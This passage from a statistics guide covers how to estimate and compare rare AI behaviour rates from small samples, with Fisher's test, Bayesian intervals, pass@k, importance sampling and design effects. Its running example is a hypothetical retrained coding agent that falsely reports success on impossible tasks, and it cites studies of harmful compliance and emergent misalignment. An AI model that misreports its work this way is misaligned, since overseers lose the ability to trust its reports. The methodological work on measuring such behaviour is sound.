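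Baas and colleagues also found that about 2,300 analyses in the ClinicalTrials.gov registry used Fisher's test, between 25% and 30% of those comparing two groups on categorical outcomes. Convenience probably explains much of this, since Fisher's test needs one short sum, while an unconditional test requires a search over every possible true rate. For two arms of 20, a computer does that search almost instantly.

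### Bayesian comparison and the prior behind Fisher's test

A Bayesian comparison uses a posterior for each arm to give the probability that one true rate is higher than the other. With uniform priors, a 1–6 split gives Beta(2, 20) and Beta(7, 15) posteriors, and a 97.8% probability that the second arm has the higher true rate. That probability is 97.6% for 0–4 and 96.7% for the coding agent's 2–7.

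This is closer to what most teams want to know than a p-value is, but it depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues explain a 1969 result by Altham that connects the two approaches. Fisher's one-sided p-value equals the Bayesian probability that the true difference is in the opposite direction to the observed one, if the priors are Beta(1, 0) for the arm with fewer cases and Beta(0, 1) for the arm with more. The first prior puts all its weight on a rate of 100% and the second on a rate of 0%. These priors are the most extreme possible against the observed result, which helps to explain why Fisher's test is conservative.

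Altham's result also gives a simple way to compute the answer under uniform priors. Replacing those extreme priors with uniform ones is equivalent to adding one clean output to the lower arm and one case to the higher arm. For 1–6, this gives 1 of 21 against 7 of 21. Fisher's one-sided p-value for that comparison is 0.022, or 2.2%, which is 100% minus the 97.8% above.

The central 95% Bayesian interval for the difference excludes zero when that probability is below 2.5%. With two arms of 20 and uniform priors, the interval excludes zero for exactly the pairs of counts that are significant under the Barnard-type test. The false positive rates and power in that test's columns above therefore apply to the interval too, and a team that doesn't want to use priors can reach the same decisions with the Barnard-type test.

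Bowyer and colleagues tested these intervals by simulation. They drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. For a single model and 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. For the difference between two independent models, the textbook interval's coverage was far below the target in small samples. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed data, also had coverage below the target for a single model.

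The textbook method handles a 0–4 split poorly. Its interval for the difference runs from 2 to 38 percentage points because the arm with no cases adds nothing to the standard error.

In contrast, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on Fisher's test contained the true value more often than their nominal confidence level. These intervals were for the odds ratio, which is the odds of a case in one arm divided by the odds in the other. They were infinitely wide in 43.5% of datasets with 3 questions, 17% with 10, 6.5% with 30 and 1.9% with 100. The upper limit is infinite whenever the arm in the denominator has no cases. With 20 outputs and a true rate of 5%, that happens 36% of the time, so a team studying rare behaviour would have this problem far more often than it occurred in these simulations.

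The Bayesian intervals came closest to their stated coverage in the main simulation, but this was expected because the true rates came from the same distribution as the prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore kept the uniform prior and repeated the comparison with true rates from other distributions, including one centred near 17%, and with fixed pairs such as 95% and 87%, which is equivalent to comparing failure rates of 5% and 13%. The Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally no worse than the textbook method's and often better, especially in small samples.

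That is a reasonable answer to the charge that a uniform prior is arbitrary, but the choice of prior can still matter in borderline cases. Suppose the team instead uses a Beta(1, 9) prior for each arm, which has a mean of 10% and suits a rare behaviour better. The probability that the second arm has the higher rate is then 97.4% for both 0–4 and 1–6, and both intervals include zero. The evidence has hardly changed, but a team that reports only whether the interval excludes zero would reverse its conclusion. Independent priors also ignore that a retrained model usually behaves much like the original.

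### Arawjo's small-sample simulations

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a broader set of simulations to choose default methods for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. For yes-or-no results from one model, the synthetic data covered 12 true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 repetitions of each scenario.

| 95% interval for one rate | Average coverage | Worst coverage in any scenario | Coverage with 15 items |
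|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Textbook | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 69.4% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100. They work badly for rare behaviours because resampling can only reproduce outputs that are already in the sample. If none of 20 outputs shows the behaviour, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, however many resamples are drawn. At a true rate of 2%, this happens in 67% of samples of 20, so the interval can contain the true rate at most a third of the time.

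Arawjo's study compares two models using paired data, in which both models answer the same items. The bootstrap also did badly here, averaging 78% coverage for yes-or-no results. Arawjo recommends an interval by Bonett and Price over the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. The Bonett and Price interval had a worst coverage of 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and wrongly found a difference in 1.2% of comparisons, compared with 2.3%. It also detected fewer real differences, 20% compared with 24%, so the recommendation reflects Arawjo's stated preference for erring slightly on the side of caution.

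For p-values, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which compares paired results using only the items on which the two models differ. On synthetic data, it had 33% power and a false positive rate of 1.9%, compared with 28% and 1.0% for the exact version. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports a similar contrast in a medical study with 2 cases in 21 under one condition and 8 in 21 under the other. The exact conditional p-value is 0.070, the mid-p value is 0.039 and the exact unconditional p-value is 0.035. The paper advises against ever reporting the exact conditional test. The pattern is similar for two independent arms, but these figures apply only to paired data.

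When two models each produce 20 outputs from the same prompt, the outputs are not paired, because one model's seventh output has no particular connection with the other's seventh. The package's recommendations for paired data therefore don't settle which test to use, and Arawjo says that its intervals for comparing independent groups are not yet validated. The results for single rates do apply, because they assume the same binomial model.

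The package also does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo describes this cutoff as loosely based on the simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control at 15 without losing power. The cutoff is a sensible default for software that handles many kinds of data, but Fisher's test and the Clopper–Pearson interval keep their guarantees at any sample size, even one as small as Fisher's eight cups of tea. The cutoff applies to the number of separate test items, so 20 outputs from one prompt would not meet it, even if they are suitable for estimating the rate on that prompt.

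### What a different test can gain

Switching to a less conservative test costs nothing, and for true rates of 10% and 35% it raises the power with 20 outputs per arm from 36% to about 48%. The earlier sample-size table, which lists figures with and without the correction for Fisher's test, gives a rough estimate of the outputs saved. At 80% power, the switch saves about 7 outputs per arm for rates of 10% and 35% and about 13 for rates of 5% and 20%, or $280 and $520 across both arms at $20 a run. In both cases the team still needs more than twice the 20 outputs per arm that it has.

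With 20 outputs per arm, no test in this section gives a significant result when the two arms have 3 or fewer cases in total. Even the chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.07 for 0 cases against 3. If both true rates are 5%, 86% of comparisons have totals this low. Significant results also still exaggerate the difference between the arms. When the true rates are 5% and 20%, the true gap is 15 points, but the smallest significant gap is 25 points with Fisher's test and 20 with the chi-squared test.

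The size of the difference is just as uncertain. Bowyer and colleagues mention Newcombe's better interval for the difference, which combines the Wilson limits of the two arms. For a 1–6 split, it runs from about 1 to 47 percentage points. A team could call this result significant or not, depending on its test, but either way it wouldn't know whether retraining had made the behaviour slightly more common or raised its rate by nearly 50 points. Halving the interval's width would take about 80 outputs per arm.

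## Experiments that sample the same prompt many times

Several research groups have sampled real models between 20 and 10,000 times on the same prompt. Some of their best-known figures are not rates, so they are easy to misapply to rare behaviours.

In *The Instability of Safety* (posted December 2025, revised October 2026), Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and five seeds, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

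For Google's Gemma 3 12B, 18% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses, compared with 26% to 28% for the other three models. Some of this variation came from the middle category, partial answers. The average across the models was 24.9%, but it fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

The share of requests that change label also depends on k, the number of responses sampled per request. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one compliant response is 18% in 20 samples and 63% in 100. With more seeds, Larsen would have found more requests that changed label, even with the same models.

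### Agreement with the majority label

Larsen also tested how many responses a safety evaluation needs. Each request to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had 20 labelled responses, and Larsen treated the most common label as the correct one. Larsen then drew smaller samples from the same 20 responses and checked whether the most common label in each sample matched the correct one.

| Responses drawn | Matched the most common of the 20 labels |
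|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |
| 20 | 100%, by construction |

On this basis Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and more for decisions about deployment.

The figure of 92.5% is high mainly because most requests were clear-cut. For 68% of requests, all 20 labels agreed, so a single response always matched. For the remaining 32%, a single response matched about 77% of the time and three responses about 85%. In a separate comparison with the majority of five responses at a single temperature, one response matched less often as temperature rose, from 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1.

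A majority label records what the model usually does with a request. If the behaviour is rare, the model usually doesn't show it, so the majority label from even a tiny sample will nearly always be right. The table gives exact probabilities for three outputs, each labelled yes or no.

| True rate | Majority of 3 outputs is "no" | At least one case in 3 outputs | At least one case in 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
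| 1% | 99.97% | 3% | 18% |
| 5% | 99.3% | 14% | 64% |
| 20% | 90% | 49% | 99% |
| 40% | 65% | 78% | almost 100% |

If a model shows a behaviour 5% of the time, the majority label from three outputs is correct 99.3% of the time, but there is an 86% chance that none of the three shows the behaviour. When none does, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 63%. The recommendation to sample three responses is therefore reasonable for sorting requests into those a model usually refuses and those it usually answers, but not for estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs.

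In one of Larsen's examples, a model was sampled 20 times, across four temperatures, on a request for a copyrighted passage. It refused 10 times, partially answered 7 times and fully complied 3 times. The most common label is "refuse", but the model fully complied in 15% of responses. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate is 3.2% to 37.9%, and even this is valid only if the true rate is the same at all four temperatures.

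Small samples also distort the estimated rates for requests that do show the behaviour. At least one response complied in 454 of the 3,504 pairings of a request with a model. For these, Larsen calculated a median of 2 expected attempts before the first compliance, or a rate of about 50%. But a pairing with a true rate of 1% would be missing from this calculation four times out of five, and its estimated rate would be at least 5% if it were included.

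### Ten thousand outputs per request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a much larger k in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 harmful requests from a public test set and drew 10,000 outputs per request from each of five open models at temperature 1, for a total of more than 15 million outputs. A judge model scored the harmfulness of every output from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. They also drew a single output per request by greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature 0.

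| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in both temperature and k. Most of the increase probably comes from k, because Angell and colleagues found that the share kept rising as they drew more outputs at temperature 1. All five models are small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's strongest systems.

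With 10,000 outputs per request, even very rare judging errors matter. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would flag at least one output for 63% of requests to a model that never misbehaves. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge makes fewer such errors. If false flags were equally likely on every output, an error rate above about 1 in 50,000 would alone have pushed Olmo's share of flagged requests above 17.9%. The judge may still make more errors on other models' outputs.

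The ranking of the models also changed with the number of outputs per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 outputs.

### "At least one in k" and the rate

If a request has a true rate of p, the chance of at least one case in k outputs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For any p above zero, this approaches 100% as k grows, while the rate stays the same. For N requests with true rates p₁ to p_N, the expected share of requests with at least one case is

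1 − (1/N) Σ (1 − pᵢ)^k, summed over i from 1 to N

This can reverse a ranking. For example, a hypothetical Model A always gives a harmful response to 2% of requests and never to the others, while a hypothetical Model B has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful response to any request.

| k | Model A: requests with at least one case | Model B: requests with at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
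| 20 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 2% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 2% | almost 100% |

The average rate of harmful outputs is 2% for model A and 0.1% for model B, whatever the value of k. A company whose users send each request once would see 20 times as many harmful outputs from model A. If users can repeat a request a thousand times, model B is the greater concern, because most requests to it would produce at least one harmful response. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B presumably switched ranks for a similar reason, with Llama having low but non-zero rates on more requests.

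A team that has seen c cases in n outputs can estimate the chance of at least one case in k outputs without bias, provided k is no larger than n:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

The fraction is the probability that k outputs picked from the n, without replacement, include none of the c cases. For 2 cases in 20 outputs and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 44.7%. Using the observed rate of 10% as p in the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 41.0%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

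No unbiased estimate exists when k is larger than n. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that adding more prompts usually doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that 90% of the prompts in a very large set don't produce the behaviour in 20 outputs. Based on that figure alone, the share that would produce it at least once in 1,000 outputs could be anywhere from 10% to 99.5%. It would be 10% if a tenth of the prompts always produced the behaviour and the rest never did, and 99.5% if every prompt produced it at the same rate of about 0.5%.

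Using the whole distribution of counts narrows the range of possible answers, but often not by enough. Singh and Singh tested this on public data with 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred maths and programming problems. They calculated the highest and lowest possible shares of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given the results of only 16 attempts per problem. The two differed by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and by a factor of more than 2,600 in the worst.

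Forecasts for large k therefore need an assumption about how rates vary between prompts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if the rates follow a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), the share of prompts with no case of the behaviour in k outputs falls in proportion to k^(−α) when k is large. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits distributions of this kind to forecast results. These forecasts depend on the shape of the distribution near zero, and small samples give little information about it. On one set of maths problems, Singh and Singh found that a beta-based forecast understated the share still unsolved by a factor of at least 85, under one of two reasonable definitions of the true share.

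A behaviour that occurs at a rate below 1/n will probably not appear in a sample of n outputs, so the alternative is to draw enough outputs to observe it. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports sampling at least 16,384 outputs per problem, and up to 32,768 for problems with fewer than 10 successes.

### How estimates settle as k grows

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared shallow and deep testing of four models on the same safety prompts. The shallow test drew three outputs per prompt at temperature zero. The deep test drew 100 at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. In the shallow test, 82% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. In the deep test, models with similar shallow scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two, and some changed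 rank. Broadwater reports that the estimated rate stabilised after about 20 to 50 outputs for most prompts.

Broadwater also reports that estimated failure rates rose with k before levelling off, and concludes that shallow tests systematically underestimate risk. The average estimated rate shouldn't rise with k, because the expected share of failures is the same for every k. At a true rate of 1%, three outputs contain no failures 97% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0%. Nearly all the other samples contain one failure, which gives an estimate of 33%. These estimates still average 1%. The share of prompts with at least one failure does rise with k. The estimated rate also rises for any group of prompts chosen because they showed no failures at first, since an estimate of zero cannot fall.

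The claim that estimates settle after 20 to 50 outputs also needs qualifying. In an initial calibration, one model failed in about 5.5% of outputs at temperature zero. For a single prompt with that true rate, the standard error of the estimate is:

| k | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13.2 points |
| 20 | 5.1 points |
| 50 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points |

After 50 outputs, the estimate changes slowly, but its standard error is still more than half the rate. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) had a model score one image 5,000 times and found that the spread of the average of k scores shrank in proportion to 1/√k. It also chose about 50 runs, because the curve looked nearly flat from there. But a 1/√k curve has no natural stopping point, and where it looks flat depends on the scale of the graph.

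Fifty runs may be plenty for estimating an average score if the scores vary little compared with their average. For a rare behaviour, the standard error has to be small compared with the rate, which is itself low. With k outputs and a true rate of p, the standard error divided by the rate is √((1 − p)/(pk)), which is close to one over the square root of the expected number of cases. Reducing this ratio to 20% takes about 25 expected cases, which means 225 outputs at a true rate of 10%, about 2,500 at 1% and about 25,000 at 0.1%.

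These figures assume independent outputs. Broadwater (2026) warns in a fuller companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, that conditions on the provider's servers could make outputs resemble each other, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small.

### Importance sampling

At $20 each, 25,000 agent runs would cost $500,000, so researchers usually look for an alternative to plain sampling when a behaviour occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs.

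Importance sampling draws outputs from a different model that shows the behaviour more often, then corrects for the difference. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% in the original model and 10% in a modified copy. About 100 of 1,000 outputs from the copy will show the behaviour. If the original is a hundredth as likely as the copy to write each of those 100 texts, each one counts as 0.01 of a case. The total is 1 case in 1,000, which is the original model's true rate. The standard error is about 9.5% of that rate, whereas with 1,000 outputs from the original it would be about 100%.

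Each text has its own weight, so the general formula is

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × P_original(xᵢ)/P_copy(xᵢ), summed over i from 1 to k

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if output xᵢ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is unbiased because the copy produces a text x with probability P_copy(x), which cancels the denominator and leaves the probability under the original model.

Angell and colleagues report that this method matched their estimates from 10,000 plain outputs while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. They could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs.

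Importance sampling requires the probabilities that both models assign to each text, and Angell and colleagues also needed the model's weights to build the copy. Most outside testers of commercial systems therefore can't use the method. The copy must also be able to produce every harmful text that the original can. If it rarely misbehaves in the same way as the original, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional text with a huge importance weight will make the estimate too high. Importance sampling also doesn't correct judging errors. At a true rate of one in a million, a judge that wrongly flags one output in 100,000 would produce ten false cases for every real one.

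Very low estimates are also hard to check. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 give a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the estimates from plain sampling used for comparison were imprecise. In their main comparison of the two methods, Angell and colleagues left out requests for which plain sampling had produced no harmful outputs. One of their estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible amount of plain sampling.

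A precise rate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

### Multilevel methods

A multilevel method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If the judge gives a graded score s, and the behaviour counts as present when s reaches a threshold τ, a team can choose intermediate levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_m = τ and write

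P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_m given s ≥ L_(m−1))

The team could split a one-in-a-million event into six steps, each with a one-in-ten probability once the previous step is reached, and estimate each probability from a modest sample. At each step, the method keeps the samples that reached it and generates new ones from them.

This needs a score for how close an output is to the behaviour, which is hard to define for something like a false report of success. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a natural candidate, the probability that an unfinished output will eventually show the behaviour. Before the model writes its first token, that probability is the rate the team is trying to estimate.

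Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a related method that samples only from the original model. It starts many outputs, each with an equal share of the total weight. At intervals, it groups the unfinished texts by a signal of progress towards the behaviour. It then copies texts in groups with few members and drops some from crowded groups. The resulting texts share their group's weight, so each group's total weight stays the same. The final estimate is the combined weight of the finished outputs that show the behaviour.

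The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the texts, but the method needs more outputs when the grouping signal is poor. For one story prompt with a rate of about 1 in 80,000, grouping by the best signal required slightly under half as many outputs as plain sampling. Grouping by the judge's score alone was less efficient than plain sampling, and random grouping was even less efficient.

In the same test, each run of Angell and colleagues' method used 14,336 outputs. Its estimates varied more from run to run than those of plain sampling would have, but they were zero much less often. The reference rate for that prompt comes from about 13 cases in 1,048,576 plain outputs, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. Both methods' average estimates lie within that interval, so the test can't show which is more accurate.

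Other multilevel studies measure rates over a distribution of prompts, with one fixed response to each. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often artificially generated prompts cause very long or repetitive responses. These behaviours suit the method because they are easy to grade. The method needs only the text of the responses, so it also works on commercial models, and some estimates used as few as 200 responses. Eshra and colleagues caution that the results depend on how they generated the prompts and do not estimate how often these behaviours occur in real use.

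A rare-event method can also fail by returning zero or by having a consistent bias. Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied both problems in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using small models and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their multilevel method, which samples the model's internal states, often did better than the strongest alternative when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate.

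### Extrapolating from the highest rates

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast the highest rate at which any request in a much larger deployment will produce the behaviour. They estimate this rate, p, for each test request and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it. From 1,000 test requests, they can forecast the highest rate among 100,000.

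When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest rate among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their misuse settings, including smaller tests, the average error was a factor of about 50. Most of these forecasts used the probability of one specific harmful text, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller experiment, they instead estimated the rates by sampling 100 or 500 outputs per request, and about three quarters of their predictions of whether the highest rate would exceed 50% were correct.

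The forecast assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, which fails if users change their requests in response to the model. It also assumes that the ten highest rates are far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test, but real deployments can be far larger.

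Twenty outputs per request would be too few for this method. Suppose that 1,000 requests all have a true rate of 5%. By chance, about 16 of them would show the behaviour in 4 or more of 20 outputs, so the ten highest observed rates would all be 20% or more. The line through those ten points would fit only sampling noise, and it would predict still higher rates in deployment even though every request's true rate is 5%.

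## Counts pooled over several prompts or training runs

Suppose the team can run its retrained coding agent only 20 times. It could give the agent one impossible task 20 times, or 20 different impossible tasks once each. If 7 of the runs produced false reports, the Clopper–Pearson interval would be 15% to 59% under either design. If the team repeated one task, the interval is a range for the true rate on that task, and the rates on other tasks could be very different. If it used 20 tasks, the interval is a range for the average true rate in the population of tasks they came from, and it gives almost no information about any single task.

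If the team picks the 20 tasks at random, the binomial model holds even if their true rates vary widely, because each run has the same probability of a false report, equal to the average rate in the population of tasks. Hand-picked prompts break this condition. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. The original study of this effect found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that its researchers selected afterwards for interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

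Sometimes only a fixed set of prompts matters, as when a product has to pass 20 particular tests. The NIST report by Keller and colleagues treats accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of questions as separate quantities, as Messing (2026) notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The two have different standard errors, so a team needs to decide which quantity it wants before it computes an interval.

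### Between-prompt and within-prompt variance

Most studies use several prompts and several outputs per prompt. Suppose a team picks N prompts at random and draws k outputs for each, and let p_i be the true rate on prompt i. The pooled rate, which is the total count divided by Nk, has variance

B/N + W/(Nk)

B is the variance of the true rates across prompts. W is the average over prompts of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance of a single yes-or-no output from prompt i. Raising k shrinks only the within-prompt part, W/(Nk). The between-prompt part, B/N, stays the same because more outputs from the same prompts give no information about other prompts.

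Take an invented population in which the agent has a true rate of 37% on 27% of tasks and never makes a false report on the rest. The average rate is 10%, B is 0.027 and W is 0.063. With five tasks, the variance is:

| k | Total outputs | Between-prompt part | Within-prompt part | Standard error of the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0054 | 0.0126 | 13.4 points |
| 4 | 20 | 0.0054 | 0.0032 | 9.2 points |
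| 20 | 100 | 0.0054 | 0.0006 | 7.8 points |
| 100 | 500 | 0.0054 | 0.0001 | 7.4 points |

Estimating the average rate from one output on each of 20 tasks gives a standard error of 6.7 points, which is smaller than that from 500 outputs on five tasks.

Miller uses the same split to plan a comparison of two models on 198 shared questions. In that example, raising k from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Using ten times as many questions instead would, by Miller's formula, lower it to 4.2 points.

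If the N prompts are the only ones of interest, B/N drops out, leaving W/(Nk). *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) covers the intermediate case, where a team samples M prompts from a fixed benchmark of N₀. It multiplies the between-prompt part by 1 − M/N₀, so testing 20 prompts out of 100 reduces that part by a fifth.

### The design effect

The two parts have a simple relationship. If μ is the average rate, then B + W = μ(1 − μ), the variance of one output from a randomly chosen prompt. Let ρ be the between-prompt share of that total:

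ρ = B / [μ(1 − μ)]

This is also the correlation between two outputs from the same prompt. It is 0 if every prompt has the same true rate, and 1 if each prompt either always or never produces the behaviour. Replacing B with ρμ(1 − μ) and W with (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ) turns the variance of the pooled rate into

[μ(1 − μ)/(Nk)] × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the binomial variance for Nk independent outputs. The second is the design effect, the factor by which shared prompts inflate that variance. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative.

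The invented population above has ρ = 0.3. With 5 prompts and k = 20, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 100 outputs are worth 100/6.7, or about 15 independent ones. Other ways of dividing 100 outputs give:

| Prompts | k | Design effect | Equivalent independent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.3 | 77 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.2 | 45 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 5 | 20 | 6.7 | 15 |
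| 1 | 100 | 30.7 | 3 |

However large k becomes, N prompts are never worth more than N/ρ independent outputs, which is 17 for five prompts.

A ρ of 0.3 is realistic for some test sets. Miller reports standard errors for a maths test of 250 questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for the shared questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a design effect of 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28.

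When groups are large, even a small ρ can produce a large design effect. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark, into its 14 subjects. For the difference between the models ranked fourth and fifth, ρ was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject the design effect was 31.5. Accounting for the grouping raised the number of questions needed to detect that difference from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

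### When one prompt supplies the cases

In this invented example, a team runs both versions of the coding agent 20 times on each of five tasks and counts the false reports.

| Task | Standard version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 3 | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 4 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 5 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Total | 3 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

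Task 3 supplies 12 of the retrained version's 13 false reports. On the other four tasks together, the counts are 2 of 80 for the standard version and 1 of 80 for the retrained one. If the team looked only at the totals, for which Fisher's test gives p = 0.016, it might report that retraining more than quadrupled the rate of false reports.

The difference on task 3 is almost certainly real, since Fisher's test on that task alone gives p = 0.0004. But it would be a mistake to generalise from it, because a sixth task might behave like task 3 or like the other four, and 200 runs on five tasks aren't enough to estimate how common each kind is.

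Pooling is more dangerous when the arms use different prompts. Suppose each arm had its own five tasks, drawn at random from the population with ρ = 0.3. The standard error of the difference would be √6.7 ≈ 2.6 times the value used in the test. Two identical models would then differ significantly at the 5% level in about 45% of comparisons.

When both versions are given the same prompts, differences between tasks affect them equally. If the versions have the same true rate on every task, Fisher's test on the totals gives even fewer false positives than usual. A significant result is therefore good evidence that the versions differ on these tasks, but not that they differ on tasks in general.

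### Tests that keep the prompts separate

Several other analyses are possible for the five-task table, and they disagree:

| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Fisher's test on the totals | p = 0.016 |
| Stratified exact test | p = 0.007 |
| Sign-flip test on the five task differences | p = 0.875 |
| Clustered standard error | 95% interval for the difference: −10 to 30 points |
| t-interval from the five task differences | 95% interval: −22 to 42 points |

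The stratified exact test takes as its null hypothesis that the two versions have the same rate on every task. It keeps the total number of cases on each task fixed and applies the hypergeometric formula task by task. Tasks 2, 4 and 5 have one case each, which is equally likely to fall in either arm, and task 3 has 13 cases to divide. Under the null hypothesis, the retrained version would get 13 or more of the 16 cases with probability 0.0037, and doubling that gives a two-sided p-value of 0.007. The test is exact however small the counts are, and it remains valid if crashes leave the arms with unequal numbers of runs on some tasks. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows a difference on at least one of these five tasks, so the test suits a fixed set of prompts.

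The simplest method for a claim about the population of tasks is to average within each prompt first. The team calculates each version's rate on each task, subtracts one version's rate from the other's, and treats the five differences as its data: 0, −5, 55, 5 and −5 points. Their mean is 10 points with a standard error of 11.4, and the t-distribution, which allows for having only five values, gives the interval of −22 to 42. The interval is only rough because differences this lopsided don't follow a bell curve.

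A sign-flip test does not assume a bell curve. If retraining has no effect, each prompt's difference is equally likely to have either sign. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign signs to the five differences, and 28 of them give a total at least as far from zero as the observed one, so p is 28/32, or 0.875. With N prompts, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^N, which is 0.031 for six prompts and 0.0625 for five, so a study with five prompts can never reach 0.05, whatever k is. Prompts on which the versions tie don't lower this minimum, and when the behaviour is rare, most prompts may tie at zero.

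When each version runs once on each shared prompt, the sign-flip test is the same as the exact McNemar test, which ignores prompts where both versions gave the same result. Suppose the original counts of 2 and 7 had come from one run of each version on each of 20 tasks. If the retrained version also failed both tasks that the standard version failed, the versions differ on five tasks, all in the same direction, and p is 0.0625. If the two versions failed on entirely different tasks, they differ on nine tasks, split 2 to 7, and p is 0.18. Fisher's test gives 0.127 in both cases. Pairing helps when the two models fail on the same prompts, but other people can use it only if the team publishes results for each prompt.

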